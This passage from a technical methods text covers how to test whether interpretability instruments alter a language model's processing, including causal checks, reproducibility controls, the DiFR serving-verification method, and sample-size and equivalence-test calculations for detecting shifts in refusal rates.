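At the smallest strength, Zamba2 and Granite looked much the same. As the strength increased, Zamba2's response grew 300-fold, while Granite's stayed flat. Neither Granite's response nor Jamba's rose above the noise, so Kim and colleagues did not count either model as leaking.

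### From causal models to instruments

Kim and colleagues tested whether language models are causal. They did not test questions, adapters or any other instrument, so it is an inference that their method also works for instruments. The inference seems safe for a question placed after a transcript, because in both cases the transcript's activations must not depend on later tokens.

To test whether a question appended to a transcript changes how the model processes the transcript, a researcher can run the transcript with two different questions of the same length and compare the activations at the transcript's positions in every layer. If an adapter switches on only at the question, the researcher should also swap in an adapter with different weights and repeat the comparison. In a model that reads in both directions, the question need not come last if a mask stops the transcript's tokens from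 attending to it, but the comparison still covers only the transcript's positions.

The positive control should imitate a fault that the instrument could plausibly have. The researcher could change a one-way mask so that one host token can attend to the instrument, switch on a late adapter one token too early, or make a copying hook add a very small vector to the activation before returning it. If the comparison misses these changes, a clean result for the real instrument is only weak evidence that it leaves the model unchanged.

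### Checks in two recent studies

Researchers often run only part of this procedure. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) saved activations from Gemma-4-31B while it chose between two paths in 4,800 small puzzles. Sion repeated 20 of the runs, and the results matched bit for bit, as the study required. Sion also recomputed the model's output scores from the saved activations and required every score in the vocabulary to be within 0.25 of the model's own. The largest difference was 0.195 for activations from after the final normalisation and 0.205 for those from before it.

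An earlier attempt had stopped because two tokens were nearly tied for the top score and the recomputed scores ranked the wrong one first. The deviation was within the limit, and the choice between the two paths was unchanged. Sion kept none of that run's activations and, before running the program again, changed it to log such near ties.

Identical repeats show that the measurement is reproducible, but a hook that changed every run in the same way would also give identical repeats. Recomputing the scores shows that the saved vectors are close to the ones the model used. Neither check compares the model with and without the hook. Sion also separates the accuracy of the recording from the truth of the hypothesis. The recordings passed every check, but a probe trained to find the path the model had not chosen was right for both puzzles in a pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a method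 that used only the text and the model's choice.

Before any experiment in *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to pass checks on reading activations, patching them and repeating a run. The test patches changed an output score by 30.55 in Qwen and 25.72 in Llama, which shows that the hooks could affect the models. Changes this large don't show that the software would have revealed a slight disturbance.

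Mishra and colleagues checked the output probabilities and repeatability for a third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but report no patching test. The model didn't write out its reasoning in the expected format on the test prompt, so they never confirmed that it does. They state this, and none of their results depend on it.

### When the bits can't match

If the server doesn't use batch-invariant kernels, two runs may differ even without the instrument. The researcher then has to decide whether the instrument's effect is larger than ordinary numerical noise. *DiFR*, a 2025 method, addresses a similar problem. It is meant to let customers check that a company is running the promised model and not a cheaper version with less precise weights.

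The method uses the fact that sampling is predictable once the random seed is known. Many serving programs sample by adding a random number $g_i$ to the score $s_i$ of each token, scaled by the temperature $\tau$, and choosing the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = s_i + \tau g_i$$

Someone with the same model and seed can compute these totals again. If $\hat{t}$ is the token that comes out on top in this reference run and $t^*$ is the token the company's model actually produced, the divergence is

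$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.7, random numbers of 0.3 and 0.5, and a temperature of 1. Adding each score to its random number gives totals of 2.3 and 2.2, so the reference run chooses the first token. If the company's model chose the second, the difference $\delta$ between the highest total and the chosen token's total is only 0.1, which a rounding difference could explain. If it chose another token with a total of 0.8, $\delta$ is 1.5, which rounding could hardly explain.

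The reference run processes the text that the company's model wrote, so one changed token doesn't make every later token look wrong. Over 98% of tokens usually match, and the checker averages $\delta$ over many tokens. To learn which averages are normal, the developers ran the correct configuration on different types and numbers of GPUs. They then measured how well the averages separated incorrect configurations from the correct one at a 1% false alarm rate.

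With 4-bit weights, 300 tokens were enough for almost perfect separation. Storing the KV cache in 8 bits was subtler and usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect in two 8-billion-parameter models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method could not reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 when the normal range included two types of GPU. When both runs used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough.

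A second version compares activations instead of tokens. It multiplies each activation by a random matrix to shorten it, then measures the distance between the shortened vectors from the two runs. This detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens, because activations differ slightly even when the chosen token is the same. But it can't detect a change that affects only how the program samples tokens.

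A researcher could test an instrument this way by treating the run with the instrument as the company's and the run without it as the reference. This is another inference, because the developers did not test it. The result would depend heavily on which runs count as normal. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching to Hugging Face's library caused divergences about as large as storing the cache in 8 bits. The developers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main comparison because they considered the differences too large to call noise. A researcher who counted those runs as normal would also have to accept an instrument with an effect of that size.

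### How many responses a comparison needs

Sometimes a researcher has only sampled outputs, or cares only about how often the model does something. Suppose that a model refuses 10% of requests, and a researcher wants to know whether attaching an instrument raises this to 12%. With separate samples for the two conditions, the number of responses needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2 \left[ p(1-p) + p'(1-p') \right]}{(p' - p)^2}$$

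where $p$ and $p'$ are the two refusal rates. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, $z_1$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, $z_2$ is 0.84. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.12 \times 0.88)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}840$$

The researcher needs about 3,840 responses with the instrument and as many without it. Detecting a rise of one point would take about 14,750 in each condition. The formula assumes independent responses, so thousands of samples from a few prompts would not be enough.

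Using the same prompts in both conditions can reduce these numbers a lot. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues recommend this in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) for checking whether a faster version of a model has become less accurate. Their test uses only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the change has no overall effect on accuracy, each version is equally likely to be the one that is right.

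For example, suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 prompts without the instrument and 120 with it. Treated as separate samples, the difference is not significant ($p \approx 0.15$). But suppose the model newly refuses 40 prompts and stops refusing 20 others. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the paired test gives good evidence of a change. If 6% of prompts change in this way, about 1,170 prompts, each run with and without the instrument, give an 80% chance of detecting the two-percentage-point rise.

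Pairing helps less when the outcome for each prompt is mostly random. If every prompt had the same 10% chance of a refusal, two independent samples would differ on 18% of prompts even with no instrument, and pairing would not help. Pairing helps most when the model nearly always refuses some prompts and almost never refuses others.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose a researcher collects 200 responses in each condition and finds 20 refusals without the instrument and 24 with it. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4.1 percentage point fall in the refusal rate to an 8.1 point rise. If the instrument raised the rate from 10% to 12%, a test of this size would detect the change only about one time in ten, so failing to find an effect is almost no evidence that there isn't one.

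To show that an instrument makes little difference, the researcher must choose the largest acceptable difference, called the margin, before collecting data. Two one-sided tests then check that the true difference is neither above the margin nor below its negative. At the 5% level, both tests pass exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. With 4,000 responses in each condition and refusal rates of 10.0% and 10.3%, the interval runs from −0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. This supports a claim that the rates differ by less than two points, but not by less than one.

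If the true rate is 10% in both conditions, the number of responses needed for an 80% chance of passing both tests with a two-point margin is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}850$$

in each condition. Halving the margin makes this four times as large. If the true difference is not zero, the test needs still more data.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar formula for paired comparisons, but with 0.842 in place of 1.282. When the true difference is zero, that value gives an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test but only about a 60% chance of passing both. The paper's tables therefore understate how much data a researcher needs for the intended 80% chance of passing both.

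The paper's main example still shows why the required number of problems can be large. Two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy on 1,000 mathematics problems. But 9.1% of answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Singh's formula requires 2,730 problems to show that the versions differ by less than two points. Using 1.282 in the formula raises this to about 3,780.

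A study that didn't set a margin in advance can still report which differences its data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for experiments that found no clear effect. In one, with 33 items, the estimated effect was −0.08 standard deviations. The data could rule out only effects of 0.43 or more in either direction, so the study calls the result inconclusive.

In a very large sample, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which has more than 11,000 pairs of edited and sham runs, therefore reports the smallest margin its data support instead of relying on a test for any difference.

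Many individual answers can also change while the overall rate stays the same. In public test results for compressed models, Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed and original models had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right. An instrument could leave the refusal rate at 10% while changing which requests the model refuses. Rounding alone changes some answers, so the researcher should compare the number of changed answers with the number that change when the host runs twice without the instrument.
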